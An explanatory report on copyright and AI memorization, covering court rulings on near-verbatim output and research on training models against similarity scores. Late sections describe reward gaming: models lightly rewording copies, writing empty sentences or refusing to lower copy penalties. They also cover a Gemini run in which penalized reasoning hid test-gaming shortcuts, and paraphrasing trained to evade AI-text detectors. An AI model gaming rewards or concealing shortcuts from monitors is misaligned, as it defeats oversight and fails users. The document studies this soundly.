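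This threshold is based on effort, and Lemley and Cooper don't quantify it. A passage's probability doesn't determine how much effort extraction takes, because a systematic search can return a passage with a probability of 0.1 percent on its first run if no other continuation is more probable. Better extraction methods could also move a work from the third group to the first without any change to the model.

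Whether a model contains a copy matters because such a model can infringe even if it never outputs the text. Each download of an open model would then make another copy, and a court could in principle order the model's destruction. A developer could respond that keeping the copy in the weights is fair use, or that a copy nobody can practically extract is too trivial to infringe, although courts haven't yet applied the de minimis rule this way. Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases, but had no clients as of July 2026.

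Lemley and Cooper would prefer a rule based on infringing outputs. They agree with much of Haviv and colleagues' policy but doubt that it describes current US law. Under such a rule, which Haviv and colleagues also favour, a court would still have to judge substantial similarity and fair use for each disputed output.

### Legal false positives and false negatives

Legally, a false positive is a lawful output that the threshold flags, and a false negative is an infringing output that it lets through. Either error can occur even when the score measures the overlap perfectly.

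Suppose a student asks a chatbot how a living novelist writes dialogue, and the answer quotes 60 consecutive words from a 90,000-word novel and discusses them line by line. A 50-token filter would correctly flag the quotation as copied text, but fair use would probably protect it.

Suppose another user asks for an original story and the model retells the same novel scene by scene, keeping its characters, their relationships and its ending. Every sentence is new, and the longest run of words shared with the book is six. The filter passes the story, but a court could find that it infringes the novel's copyright.

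Raising the limit to 70 words would allow the student's quotation but still miss the retelling. Lowering it to six words would catch the retelling but also flag many ordinary sentences that happen to share six words with some book.

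## What have courts decided about near-verbatim output?

A court in Munich has held that near-verbatim AI outputs infringe copyright, and a court in New York has let similar claims go forward. Neither used a similarity score or a word count to decide whether an output copied a work. The judges read or listened to the output and the original, and considered how simple the prompts were. Most of the numbers in these cases come from the parties, who use them to argue about how rare copying is or which works a company copied.

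| Case | Works | Main ruling | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA v. OpenAI, Munich | Song lyrics | Outputs and model infringe (November 2025) | Under appeal in August 2026 |
| GEMA v. Suno, Munich | Music of six songs | Outputs, model and training infringe (July 2026) | Not final; time to appeal still open in early September 2026 |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI, London | Photographs | The model is not a copy (November 2025) | Judge gave permission to appeal in December 2025 |
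| Bartz v. Anthropic, San Francisco | Books | Training is fair use, but downloading pirated copies is not (June 2025) | Settlement agreed in September 2025 |
| Kadrey v. Meta, San Francisco | Books | Training is fair use on the evidence presented (June 2025) | Judgment for Meta on that claim |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross, Third Circuit | Legal summaries | Ruling against Ross (2026) | Court said it was not a generative AI case |
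| Publishers and authors v. OpenAI, New York | Articles and books | Claims over outputs survived early challenges (2025) | Summary judgment undecided in mid-November 2026 |

### Lyrics and melodies in Munich

GEMA, the German royalty society, has won two cases before the same chamber of the Munich I Regional Court. The first, decided on 11 November 2025, concerned the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests. Nobody disputed that the lyrics were in OpenAI's training data. The judges compared them with the outputs and ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. They held that the outputs infringed copyright, that the model contained copies of the lyrics, and that OpenAI, not the users who wrote the prompts, was responsible for the outputs. The ruling was under appeal as of August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA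 v Suno AI* (2026).

The reasoning resembles the researchers' 50-token convention but sets no numerical threshold. A request for a song's lyrics supplies little more than the title, so a long match has to come from the model's weights unless the chatbot has searched the web.

The second case was harder because GEMA's prompts contained part of each song. Suno, an American company, runs a service that turns written prompts into recordings. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". GEMA was suing over the music, and the prompts gave no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement.

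Suno argued that the lyrics still revealed much of the tune, because the number of syllables and their stresses dictate the rhythm and the outline of the melody. GEMA replied that lyrics determine only which syllables carry the stress. The judges sided with GEMA. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, they found the prompts simple and open-ended, and held that these had not predetermined the output. Cooper raises the same concern as Suno about summaries in extraction prompts. Giving Suno the lyrics of songs released after its training, and comparing its melodies with the real ones, would show how much of a tune the lyrics alone determine.

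GEMA entered the same prompt repeatedly for each song, from four times for the chorus of "Mambo No. 5" to 124 for "Big in Japan" and 176 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". Suno counted 338 attempts in all and argued that this effort had produced the similar outputs. GEMA said its other attempts had also produced infringing music, and that it had picked the output that showed the infringement most strikingly.

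These counts don't give a success rate, since the 176 prompts could have produced one close copy or dozens. Each prompt generates two recordings, so the worst case for GEMA is one close copy in 352, or about 0.28 percent. That is above the 0.1 percent chance that Cooper and colleagues require to call a passage extractable, although they tested text.

The judges established the similarity by listening, and they did not require the outputs to be identical to the originals. At the hearing on 9 March 2026, they had every original and every disputed output played aloud. They read expert reports from both sides but declined to appoint their own expert. PPC Land reports that they compared details such as bass figures and upbeats, and found that the connection to the original was still audible after a major sixth was replaced with a minor one.

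Before comparing the songs, the judges worked out what each composer could protect. "Rasputin" has a riff and part of a verse that clearly resemble a Turkish folk song, but the judges found the song original because its writers had combined this material with a new chorus. A similarity score for the whole melody would count the folk tune as copied material.

### How a number of attempts affected the law

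The 176 attempts did matter to one part of GEMA's case. German copyright law gives authors the right to make a work available for people to access whenever they like. The judges rejected GEMA's claim under this right because a user who may need 176 attempts cannot get the song whenever they like. But they upheld the claim under a broader right of communication to the public. They did not say how few attempts would have been enough for the narrower right.

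Suno had 2.21 million visitors in October 2024, so the judges also thought there was clearly a significant effect on the market, even if only one in four or one in 176 prompts produced a substantially similar piece.

That conclusion about the effect on the market depends on how many visitors enter the lyrics of an existing song, as well as on the success rate. If all 2.21 million did so once, a success rate of one in 176 would produce about 12,600 close copies a month. If one in a thousand did, it would produce about 13. GEMA said that forum and social media posts showed that entering existing lyrics was common, and Suno said it was neither regular nor usual.

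### Safeguards and the model itself

Suno told the court that its filter reliably stopped users from entering protected lyrics word for word. It also cited limits on artist names, a procedure for reporting infringing songs, and terms of use that prohibit infringement. GEMA answered that these safeguards were not in place when it sued, and that they address outputs but not what the model has memorized.

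The judges also held that storing the songs in the model's parameters is itself a reproduction, and ordered Suno to stop doing so in Germany. This matters more for filters in general than the first answer, because even a perfect output filter would leave the songs in the model and so would not satisfy the order.

Suno had argued that its parameters could not hold even 1 percent of its training data, and asked why the model would have kept these six songs in particular. Research on memorization suggests the reason may be that models tend to memorize what recurs in their training data, and hit songs are likely to recur. The judges inferred memorization by comparing the training recordings with the outputs. They considered it irrelevant that the model stores probabilities instead of audio files, and compared this to MP3 and JPEG compression.

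EU law lets companies copy works for automated analysis, known as text and data mining, under certain conditions. The judges held that this exception does not cover keeping the work in the model, because that copy serves no further analysis. They also rejected Suno's fair use defence for the training itself, which took place in the United States.

GEMA can provisionally enforce the orders if it provides security of 150,000 euros for each of the four main prohibitions. A breach can cost Suno up to 250,000 euros. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) noted on 7 September that the deadline for an appeal had not yet passed.

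In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided on 4 November 2025, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about an image model. The photo agency argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy of its pictures, but the judge found that the model's weights do not store or reproduce them. Getty had also sued over outputs, but it dropped that claim during the trial after Stability AI blocked the prompts that had produced them, so the court never decided whether those outputs infringed.

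Recognisable copies of particular songs were central to the Munich court's finding about the model, while the London judge decided a general question about how the model in that case stores information. Neither court adopted the approach that Lemley and Cooper suggest, under which a model could contain a copy of one work and not of another, depending on how easily each can be extracted.

### American cases without copied outputs

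The two main American rulings on training came in June 2025, and neither plaintiff group had shown infringing outputs.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. They did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies. Judge William Alsup assumed that the model had memorized their books, but noted that Anthropic used software to filter the model's outputs before they reached users. He held that the training was fair use, and wrote that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. Because Alsup did not treat memorization alone as decisive, the filter helped Anthropic in a way that it could not have helped Suno.

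He also held that Anthropic's downloading of pirated books was not fair use. PPC Land reports that the company then agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the ruling on training.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, tests designed to make Llama reproduce the authors' books produced no more than about 50 words from any of them. Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that Llama could not reproduce enough of the books to matter. He weighed the test result as evidence and did not set a 50-word limit. He ruled for Meta, but stressed that the authors had presented a weak record and that his decision covered only them.

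The result depended heavily on which authors had sued. In Lemley and Cooper's test, Llama 3.1 70B could not continue plaintiff Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, though it can reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book. Cooper and colleagues later found that 31.3 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by another plaintiff, Ta-Nehisi Coates, counts as memorized in that model. Much of that text may still be too improbable to extract, so the finding does not contradict the evidence in court.

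The Munich judges distinguished both American decisions in the Suno case on the ground that GEMA had produced recognisable infringing outputs.

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* shows another way to prove copying. Ross, a start-up, had built a legal search tool using questions that a contractor's lawyers had written. Thomson Reuters said the lawyers had copied its headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court decision. In February 2025 the trial judge compared 2,830 headnotes with the questions one by one and found that 2,243 had been copied. When a question was closer to the headnote than to the underlying court decision, he treated that as strong evidence of copying.

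This resembles a matched comparison because it tests the other likely explanation for the match. The case also concerned copies made while building the product, since Ross's tool showed users court decisions and not headnotes. The Third Circuit ruled against Ross in 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed it was not a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in AI suits almost immediately. OpenAI is already trying to distinguish the ruling.

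### Agreed guardrails and identical copies

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers alleged that Claude reproduced song lyrics, sometimes when the prompt didn't name the song. In one of their examples, a request for a song about the death of Buddy Holly produced lines from Don McLean's "American Pie". That prompt contains none of the protected text, so it avoids the dispute over leakage from the prompt.

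In January 2025 the judge approved an agreement that settled part of the dispute. It covered guardrails, the measures that keep Claude from reproducing lyrics. Anthropic agreed to maintain its existing guardrails and apply them to new models. It could change how they worked as long as this did not materially reduce their effectiveness, so the standard was their earlier performance and not a fixed score. The publishers could report failures, which Anthropic had to investigate. In March 2025 the judge refused the publishers' request for a preliminary injunction against training on their lyrics.

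The American ruling closest to a strict threshold is in *Doe v. GitHub*, on a claim about copyright notices. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts the removal of information such as an author's name or licence terms. Programmers alleged that GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, reproduced their code without this information. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the claim because they had not shown Copilot producing an identical copy of their code. The Ninth Circuit agreed that December to hear an appeal on whether the law requires an identical copy.

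An identity rule sets the similarity threshold at 100 percent, so a single renamed variable could defeat the claim. Ippolito and colleagues found that Copilot sometimes made small changes to memorized code without being asked. Under such a rule, a developer could escape this kind of liability because its model copies imperfectly. The rule does not apply to an ordinary infringement claim, which requires only substantial similarity.

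The EU's Court of Justice received its first case about a chatbot's answers in April 2025, when a Hungarian court referred questions from *Like Company v. Google*. A news publisher had complained that Google's chatbot summarised one of its articles. The Hungarian court asked whether an answer infringes if it contains text that is partly identical to the article and long enough to be protected. It also asked whether the chatbot's provider is responsible when a user's prompt refers to the article. EU law gives press publishers a right over online uses of their articles, but it excludes "very short extracts" and does not define their length.

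### Summaries of news and novels in New York

The largest American dispute over outputs is before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. It combines about a dozen lawsuits, including those *The New York Times* and the Authors Guild filed in 2023.

In his early rulings, Stein considered only whether the complaints described a plausible claim. In April 2025 he allowed a claim that OpenAI and Microsoft were responsible for their users' infringement. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that he relied on the plaintiffs' many examples of outputs and on "widely publicized" reports of copying by users. The plaintiffs did not have to show how often copying happened.

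Judge Stein treated summaries of news articles and novels differently. In a 2025 ruling in the newspapers' case, he held that works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas, which defeated a claim over summaries of news articles. OpenAI later asked him to dismiss the authors' claims on the same ground, but he refused in October 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains that those claims concerned ChatGPT's summaries of novels and its outlines for possible sequels. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025), Stein relied on two outputs about George R.R. Martin's books to show substantial similarity.

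A test of shared wording could give summaries of novels and of news reports the same low score, even though a novel's author invents its plot and characters and the events in a news report are not invented. The October ruling let the claim proceed without finding that OpenAI had infringed.

### The publishers' own thresholds

On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points that no reasonable jury could dispute. According to PPC Land, the publishers proposed numerical thresholds that compare each article with the copy in the defendants' data rather than with a chatbot's answer.

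The *Times* and the *Daily News* group ask for judgment on an article if the defendants' copy contains at least 80 percent of the article's three-word sequences and shares at least 16 consecutive words with it. They first remove quoted material, which does a small part of the legal filtering that separates an author's own words from other people's.

Ziff Davis, another publisher in the case, uses different tests. It counts a copy as exact if at least 95 percent of the article's words appear in it. It accepts a revised version at 80 percent if the two texts also have a Jaccard similarity above 50 percent:

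Jaccard similarity = different words found in both texts ÷ different words found in either text

The second condition excludes long pages that happen to contain most of an article's vocabulary. Suppose an article uses 400 different words, a web page uses 1,200, and they share 360. The page contains 90 percent of the article's words, but the Jaccard similarity is 360/(400 + 1,200 − 360), or 29 percent, so the page fails the test.

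The publishers leave every article below these thresholds to a jury. A missed copy therefore matters much less than it would in a filter or a legal rule, because the publisher can still prove the copying at trial. A threshold can work well for this purpose even if it misses many copies, as long as nearly everything above it is a real copy. Stein has not said whether he accepts the publishers' numbers.

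### Rarity against ease of extraction

OpenAI argues that its models almost never reproduce the works, citing mainly the 24 verbatim copies that its expert found in 20 million ChatGPT conversations. It also criticizes the experiments in which the plaintiffs obtained more text. In the authors' case, OpenAI (2026) says that the plaintiffs' expert relied almost entirely on prompts that quoted passages from the books and told the model to continue them. In the news case, OpenAI describes its own expert's adversarial prompts as techniques that "no ordinary user would conceive of".

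Whether that objection succeeds depends on what the plaintiffs want to prove. Prompting a model with the opening of a passage is the standard test for memorization. If the model continues the passage with text that was not in the prompt, that output is evidence about what the weights contain, however unusual the prompt was. It is much weaker evidence that readers use ChatGPT in place of the newspaper, which matters for the market factor in fair use.

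OpenAI also points to the Google Books case, in which a federal appeals court found fair use in 2015. The plaintiffs' researchers had obtained 16 percent of a book's text through Google's search results. PPC Land reports that OpenAI compares this with its opponents' experiments on ChatGPT, which extracted on average less than 4.4 percent of each article they partly recovered.

The percentages measure different things. Google's 16 percent consisted of short, scattered snippets that Google chose to display, and the court relied on that fragmentation. A chatbot may reproduce one continuous passage, which is more useful to a reader than the same number of words in fragments. Articles are also much shorter than books, so 4.4 percent of an article may be only a sentence or two.

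The publishers argue that rare outputs do not excuse the copying. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises their brief of 23 October, which argues that the companies copied whole articles, that training and web search serve the same purpose as the originals, and that the companies must prove there is no market harm. On this view, the infringement happens during training, even if no user ever receives a copied sentence.

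OpenAI's expert also studied 68 alleged copies that the two sides had found and concluded that users could easily have recognised the source in 63 of them. OpenAI offers this finding in response to the publishers' claim that it removed copyright notices. Overlap scores don't measure whether the reader knows whose words they are reading.

### What OpenAI's safeguards can show

OpenAI describes four measures against regurgitation. It removes repeated passages from its training data, adjusts training to discourage memorization, teaches its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and checks outputs with a Bloom filter. It says checking against all its training text would be infeasible, so the filter holds only the sequences its models were most likely to regurgitate in internal tests.

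Such a filter is efficient, but if the tests fail to elicit a memorized passage, the passage stays out of the index and a user with a different prompt may still obtain it. The filter also reduces the number of copies in the conversation logs, so the 88 million earlier outputs that the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over would be better evidence of what the models themselves produce.

OpenAI concedes in its brief that pretraining cannot distinguish common idioms and public-domain texts from copyrighted passages that many websites quote, because all of them are frequent patterns. OpenAI uses this to explain why prevention is difficult, but a filter that relies on frequency or overlap has the same problem.

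The publishers have asked the court to sanction OpenAI for its handling of evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports their allegation that the company deleted conversation logs and hid for two years that it had tools for searching outputs for their articles. According to PPC Land, the publishers are seeking judgment on outputs only against Microsoft for now, and they don't consider the issue ready for judgment against OpenAI until the court decides on sanctions. Stein could therefore rule on training without deciding whether any ChatGPT answer infringed.

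The US Department of Justice filed a statement supporting OpenAI's fair use defence on 3 September. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that Stein approved 56 briefs from outside organisations and individuals on 6 November and had not yet ruled on fair use by 11 November.

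## What happens when a model is trained against the similarity score?

Training a model to lower its similarity score usually makes long verbatim copies rarer, but the score can also fall because the model rewords the same text, writes less or refuses to answer. OpenAI told the New York court that it adjusts training to discourage memorization. Any such adjustment needs a way to identify copying, and an overlap score is an obvious candidate because software can compute it for millions of outputs.

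According to the usual statement of Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, but the same reasoning applies to similarity scores. A model that has memorized an article normally isn't trained to disguise its copying, so copies get high scores and other text gets low ones. Ippolito and colleagues chose their BLEU cut-off of 0.75 by reading outputs from models that had not been trained to disguise copying.

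Training a model against the similarity score makes low-scoring outputs more likely. The model can lower its score by writing something new, but also by changing one word in eight of a copied passage or by writing almost nothing. It will tend towards whichever method least reduces its reward for the other things it is trained to do.

### Three outputs and a penalty

Suppose a user asks for a short passage on a subject, and the model has memorized a very good one. It can copy the passage exactly, reword it lightly or write new text. Each output below has invented scores for quality and for similarity to the memorized passage.

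| Output | Quality | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Light rewording | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| New text | 0.7 | 0.05 |

The developer trains the model with this reward:

reward = quality − w × similarity

The weight w sets how heavily the reward penalizes similarity. The light rewording gets a higher reward than the exact copy when 0.95 − 0.45w > 1 − w, which means w is above about 0.09. It gets a higher reward than the new text when 0.95 − 0.45w > 0.7 − 0.05w, which means w is below 0.625.

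| Penalty | Exact copy | Light rewording | New text | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.70 | Exact copy |
| w = 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.69 | Light rewording |
| w = 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.67 | Light rewording |
| w = 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.66 | New text |
| Fixed penalty of 0.5 above a similarity of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | Light rewording |

The last row replaces the sliding penalty with a threshold, and the light rewording scores highest because it incurs no penalty. Raising the fixed penalty from 0.5 to 5 would not change this. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would penalize this rewording, but a slightly heavier one with a similarity of 0.38 and a quality of 0.93 would still score higher than the new text.

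A larger w makes new text the best choice here, but it also affects requests where the user wants exact words. If someone asks for the Gettysburg Address, the correct answer has a quality of 1.0 and a similarity of 1.0. A polite refusal with a quality of 0.1 and a similarity of 0 gets a higher reward than the speech once w exceeds 0.9.

Penalizing similarity of meaning doesn't solve the problem either. An embedding might score the light rewording at 0.95 and the new text at 0.9, because both are about the same subject. With those scores, the exact copy gets the highest reward when the penalty weight w is below 0.9, and the refusal does when w is above 0.9, so no weight makes the new text the best choice.

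### Rewarding difference from the training text

Kassem (2023), in *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy*, trained GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, using a reward much like this one. Each model read 50 tokens of a passage and wrote the next 50, using 15,000 passages chosen because they are easy to extract. The less its continuation resembled the real one, the higher its reward. A further penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour, for instance by writing only blank spaces.

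Kassem tried rewards based on BLEU (shared wording) and on BERTScore (similar meaning). The table gives results for the largest model. Dissimilarity is 100 minus the BLEU score. Perplexity measures how unlikely the new text is under the original model, so higher perplexity means less fluent writing.

| Training of GPT-Neo 2.7B | Dissimilarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 1.9 |
| BERTScore reward, 4 epochs | 61.8 | 4.5 |
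| BLEU reward, 4 epochs | 71.5 | 6.1 |
| BLEU reward, 8 epochs | 83.1 | 8.4 |

The number of continuations with a BLEU score above 0.75 fell from 1,036 to 321 for this model, and from 910 to 497 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. So the training reduced near-verbatim copying, with some loss of fluency.

The order in which the model found ways to raise its reward is more informative than the totals. It first wrote the same text in capitals or in lower case, then changed single words and numbers, then several words at a time, and eventually rephrased whole passages. The invented example would predict this progression from light edits to real rewriting. With too much training, the model produced strings of question marks or repeated one word. Kassem stopped training at a point that balanced dissimilarity against fluency.

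Some of the changes also made the text false. Kassem's example of a good outcome is a model that replaces a person's memorized street address with an invented one, which protects the person's privacy. But a news chatbot that learned the same behavior would lower its BLEU score by changing the number of people killed in a flood.

Longer prompts brought some of the copying back. When Kassem added 100 tokens of earlier context, the trained 2.7-billion-parameter model's average BLEU score rose from 38 to 55, still well below the untrained model's 89 with the same prompts.

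### Teaching a model to prefer the paraphrase

ParaPO (2025) avoids some of these problems because the model never receives a similarity score as a reward. Chen and colleagues used the score only to choose the training material. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the first 64 tokens of passages from a million web documents and kept the passages where the model's next 32 tokens were closest to the real text by ROUGE-L. A larger model then paraphrased each passage.

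Training used a method called direct preference optimization, which compares how much the probability of each version has changed since training began:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P₁(paraphrase) ÷ P₀(paraphrase)) − log(P₁(original) ÷ P₀(original))])

P₀ is a text's probability before training, P₁ is its current probability, and β is a scaling factor. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start of training P₁ equals P₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the paraphrase and halves that of the original, the bracket is log 4, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The model can't lower the loss by changing a few capitals in its output, because the loss depends only on the probabilities of two fixed texts.

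Chen and colleagues compared ParaPO training on memorized passages with unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular text, and with ParaPO training on randomly chosen passages.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Book excerpts reproduced | Web passages reproduced | 11-grams in creative writing found in the Pile | Quotations recalled on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.6% | 33.4% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
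| Unlearning the test books | 0.0% | 28.3% | 17.7% | 17.0% |
| ParaPO, random passages | 12.6% | 24.4% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| ParaPO, memorized passages | 1.6% | 21.6% | 12.9% | 1.5% |

Unlearning removed copying from the books it targeted but left copying in creative writing almost unchanged. ParaPO reduced copying in every test, although none of the test passages were in its training set, which is good evidence that the model learned something general about memorized text. ParaPO also lowered the probability of held-out web passages most where the original model had assigned them high probability, as it does to memorized text.

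However, the model lost nearly all its ability to quote, and its scores for general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning each fell by about three to five points. Qwen2.5 7B, the other model tested, kept more of its quotations (12.5 percent, down from 31.0) and lost little elsewhere.

Shorter matches hardly changed. In Llama's stories, the share of 11-grams that also occur in the Pile fell from 17.3 to 14.0 percent, but the share of 5-grams fell only from 99.0 to 98.4. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model still starts to reproduce a memorized passage and diverges from it only after a long stretch. The 5-gram figures only weakly support this, because almost any five-token run occurs somewhere in the Pile's 800 gigabytes of text. If they are right, the training taught the model to break up its copies, and a measure of long runs would overstate the improvement.

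### Where the memorized text goes

Chen and colleagues conclude that the verbatim memory stays in the model, which learns to suppress it. Their evidence comes from a version of the training for chatbots. They started from Tulu 3 8B, a chatbot built on Llama 3.1 8B, and put a short instruction before each training pair. Training favoured the paraphrase when the instruction was "Copying: No" and the original when it was "Copying: Yes". They also mixed in ordinary training examples to preserve the model's other abilities.

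| Tulu 3 8B | Web passages reproduced | Quotations recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Before ParaPO | 19.9% | 28.0% |
| After ParaPO, "Copying: Yes" | 16.1% | 27.5% |
| After ParaPO, "Copying: No" | 7.6% | 10.5% |

The last two rows come from the same weights, so those weights must still encode the quotations that disappear when the instruction is "No". This is strong evidence about the variant but weaker evidence about ordinary ParaPO, because the variant's training rewarded exact wording in some examples. Llama's quotation recall of 1.5 percent could mean that the model had forgotten the quotations or that it had only stopped writing them.

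Other results make it safer to assume that the training suppresses memorized text without erasing it. Ordinary chatbot training, with no paraphrase pairs, had already cut Tulu's reproduction of book excerpts from 16.0 to 1.2 percent. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* found that fine-tuning a different Llama model brought memorized text back after chatbot training had hidden much of it.

Users who never see the copied text have little reason to care about the distinction, but it is very important to a developer who releases the weights, because anyone can train them further. It is also very important in Munich, where the court treats songs memorized in the model as copies in themselves.

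### Unlearning and the story underneath

A model penalized for reproducing a text's wording might still reproduce its plot and characters. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) tested for this with EU copyright law in mind. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on about 500 excerpts from Dutch literature published before 1900, in English and modern Dutch translations, then made it unlearn about 130 of them. Their method, negative preference optimization, resembles the ParaPO loss without the paraphrase. It lowers the probability of the unwanted passages, while another term keeps the model's behaviour on the other works close to what it was.

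The researchers used software to measure shared wording. For style and content, they had GPT-5-nano compare each output with its source and place it in one of five bands, from clearly different (0) to near-identical (1.0). The table gives average scores for the works that the trained model was supposed to forget.

| What the score compares | Original model, English and Dutch | After fine-tuning | After unlearning |
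|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.05 and 0.04 | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0 for exact matches, 0.15 to 0.20 for BLEU and ROUGE-L |
| Style and narrative voice | 0.18 and 0.08 | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| Characters, plot, scenes and setting | 0.21 and 0.04 | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.15 to 0.35 |

After unlearning, exact matches disappeared, and the scores for style, plot and character also fell steeply. The average output scored near 0.3, around the "somewhat different" band, which suggests that unlearning changes more than the surface. But some outputs still scored as very similar or near-identical to their sources, most often in setting and character, so the low average includes a few close retellings.

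Scharrenberg and Sun argue that a model can pass every overlap test and still tell the same story in the same way. The close outputs that remained after unlearning make that plausible, but the experiment can't show how much of the similarity came from memorization. The prompts for the unlearned model named characters, settings or events from the source, while those for the original model described only general scenarios. A model never trained on the book could score well on character and setting by following the more specific prompts. The original model's score of 0.21 for content in English also falls within the range of scores after unlearning.

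The paper reports that no unlearned model returned to the original model's level. But the table it cites for this compares unlearned models with fine-tuned ones, on the works they were meant to keep. The table does show that unlearning had a side effect, since exact matches with those works fell from 100 to 55 percent in English.

The test was also small. It used one model with about a billion parameters, and the researchers checked the AI judge against only 50 pairs of texts, which they had written themselves. The judge's errors were largest on two scores, one of which was character similarity. Scharrenberg and Sun treat the results as measurements of similarity and leave legal judgment to lawyers.

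### Less copying, more refusals

The clearest case of a model escaping a copy penalty involves search-assisted answers. There the model copies from retrieved passages rather than from its weights, but the penalty works the same way.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, began with a reward that many developers use, the share of an answer's sentences that a separate model judges the passages to support. Copied sentences nearly always pass, so training on this reward taught Qwen3.5-9B to copy. On one set of questions, the share of its words in copied runs of at least five words rose from 38.8 to 72.8 percent, and its answers shrank from 74 words to 14.

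The researchers then subtracted a copy penalty from the reward, weighted so that a copied sentence would receive no more reward than one the model had written itself. Copying fell as intended, but the answers got much worse.

| Qwen3.5-9B on one set of questions | Before training | With the copy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the passages | 38.8% | 11.8% |
| Empty sentences | 21.5% | 67.4% |
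| Questions the model declined | 6.1% | 64.5% |
| Score for containing the correct answers | 45.5 | 20.2 |
| Share of sentences with support | 87.1% | 92.0% |

An empty sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The checker accepts these sentences and they copy little, so they satisfy both parts of the reward. Someone looking only at the copying and support figures would conclude that the training had worked.

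The effect varied widely between models. The next table averages five sets of questions, three of which the researchers had kept out of training.

| Model | Words copied | Empty sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.1% → 6.2% | 27.9% → 82.3% | 4.9% → 79.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 29.8% → 19.7% | 26.3% → 36.3% | 5.3% → 28.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.0% → 15.5% | 24.2% → 29.6% | 4.7% → 7.0% |
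| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.3% → 18.9% | 20.1% → 28.3% | 4.3% → 7.5% |

The Llama models more than halved their copying with only a modest rise in refusals. Each result for the penalty comes from a single training run, so some of the difference between models may be chance. The penalty was also added to a reward that ignored whether an answer was useful. Rewarding usefulness would discourage refusals, but the model could still lightly reword what it copies.

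Pham and colleagues got better results by rewarding a sentence only if it is not copied, says more than the question does and is supported by the passages. Training then compares each sentence with all the others the model wrote for the same question, so a copied sentence can't benefit from the good sentences around it. Qwen3.5-9B's copying fell only from 28.1 to 22.2 percent, but its empty sentences halved, its refusals almost disappeared and it wrote about 40 percent more supported sentences of its own.

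The copying test in this method still looks only for matching words, so it counts a close paraphrase as the model's own sentence, as the researchers acknowledge. They checked for such paraphrases separately and found fewer after training than before in 17 of 20 combinations of model and question set.

### A parallel from hidden shortcuts

Google has described a similar failure in a different kind of training. A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it is about to take a shortcut, such as gaming a test instead of solving the problem. In one small training run that was not part of any product, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered this reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

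Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

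*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The run involved no copied text, so it is not evidence about regurgitation. As in the copying cases, though, training acted on a visible sign of the behaviour, and the sign became rarer while the behaviour did not. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training against AI-text detectors lowers the detectors' scores, and that optimizing those scores alone makes the paraphrases less faithful to the original meaning.

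### Is less verbatim copying a real gain?

A developer could reply that this expects too much of the training. Long verbatim passages could replace the original for a reader, and they are the easiest kind of copying to prove. After ParaPO, about nine out of ten copied book excerpts no longer appear in the model's output, though the weights may still hold them.

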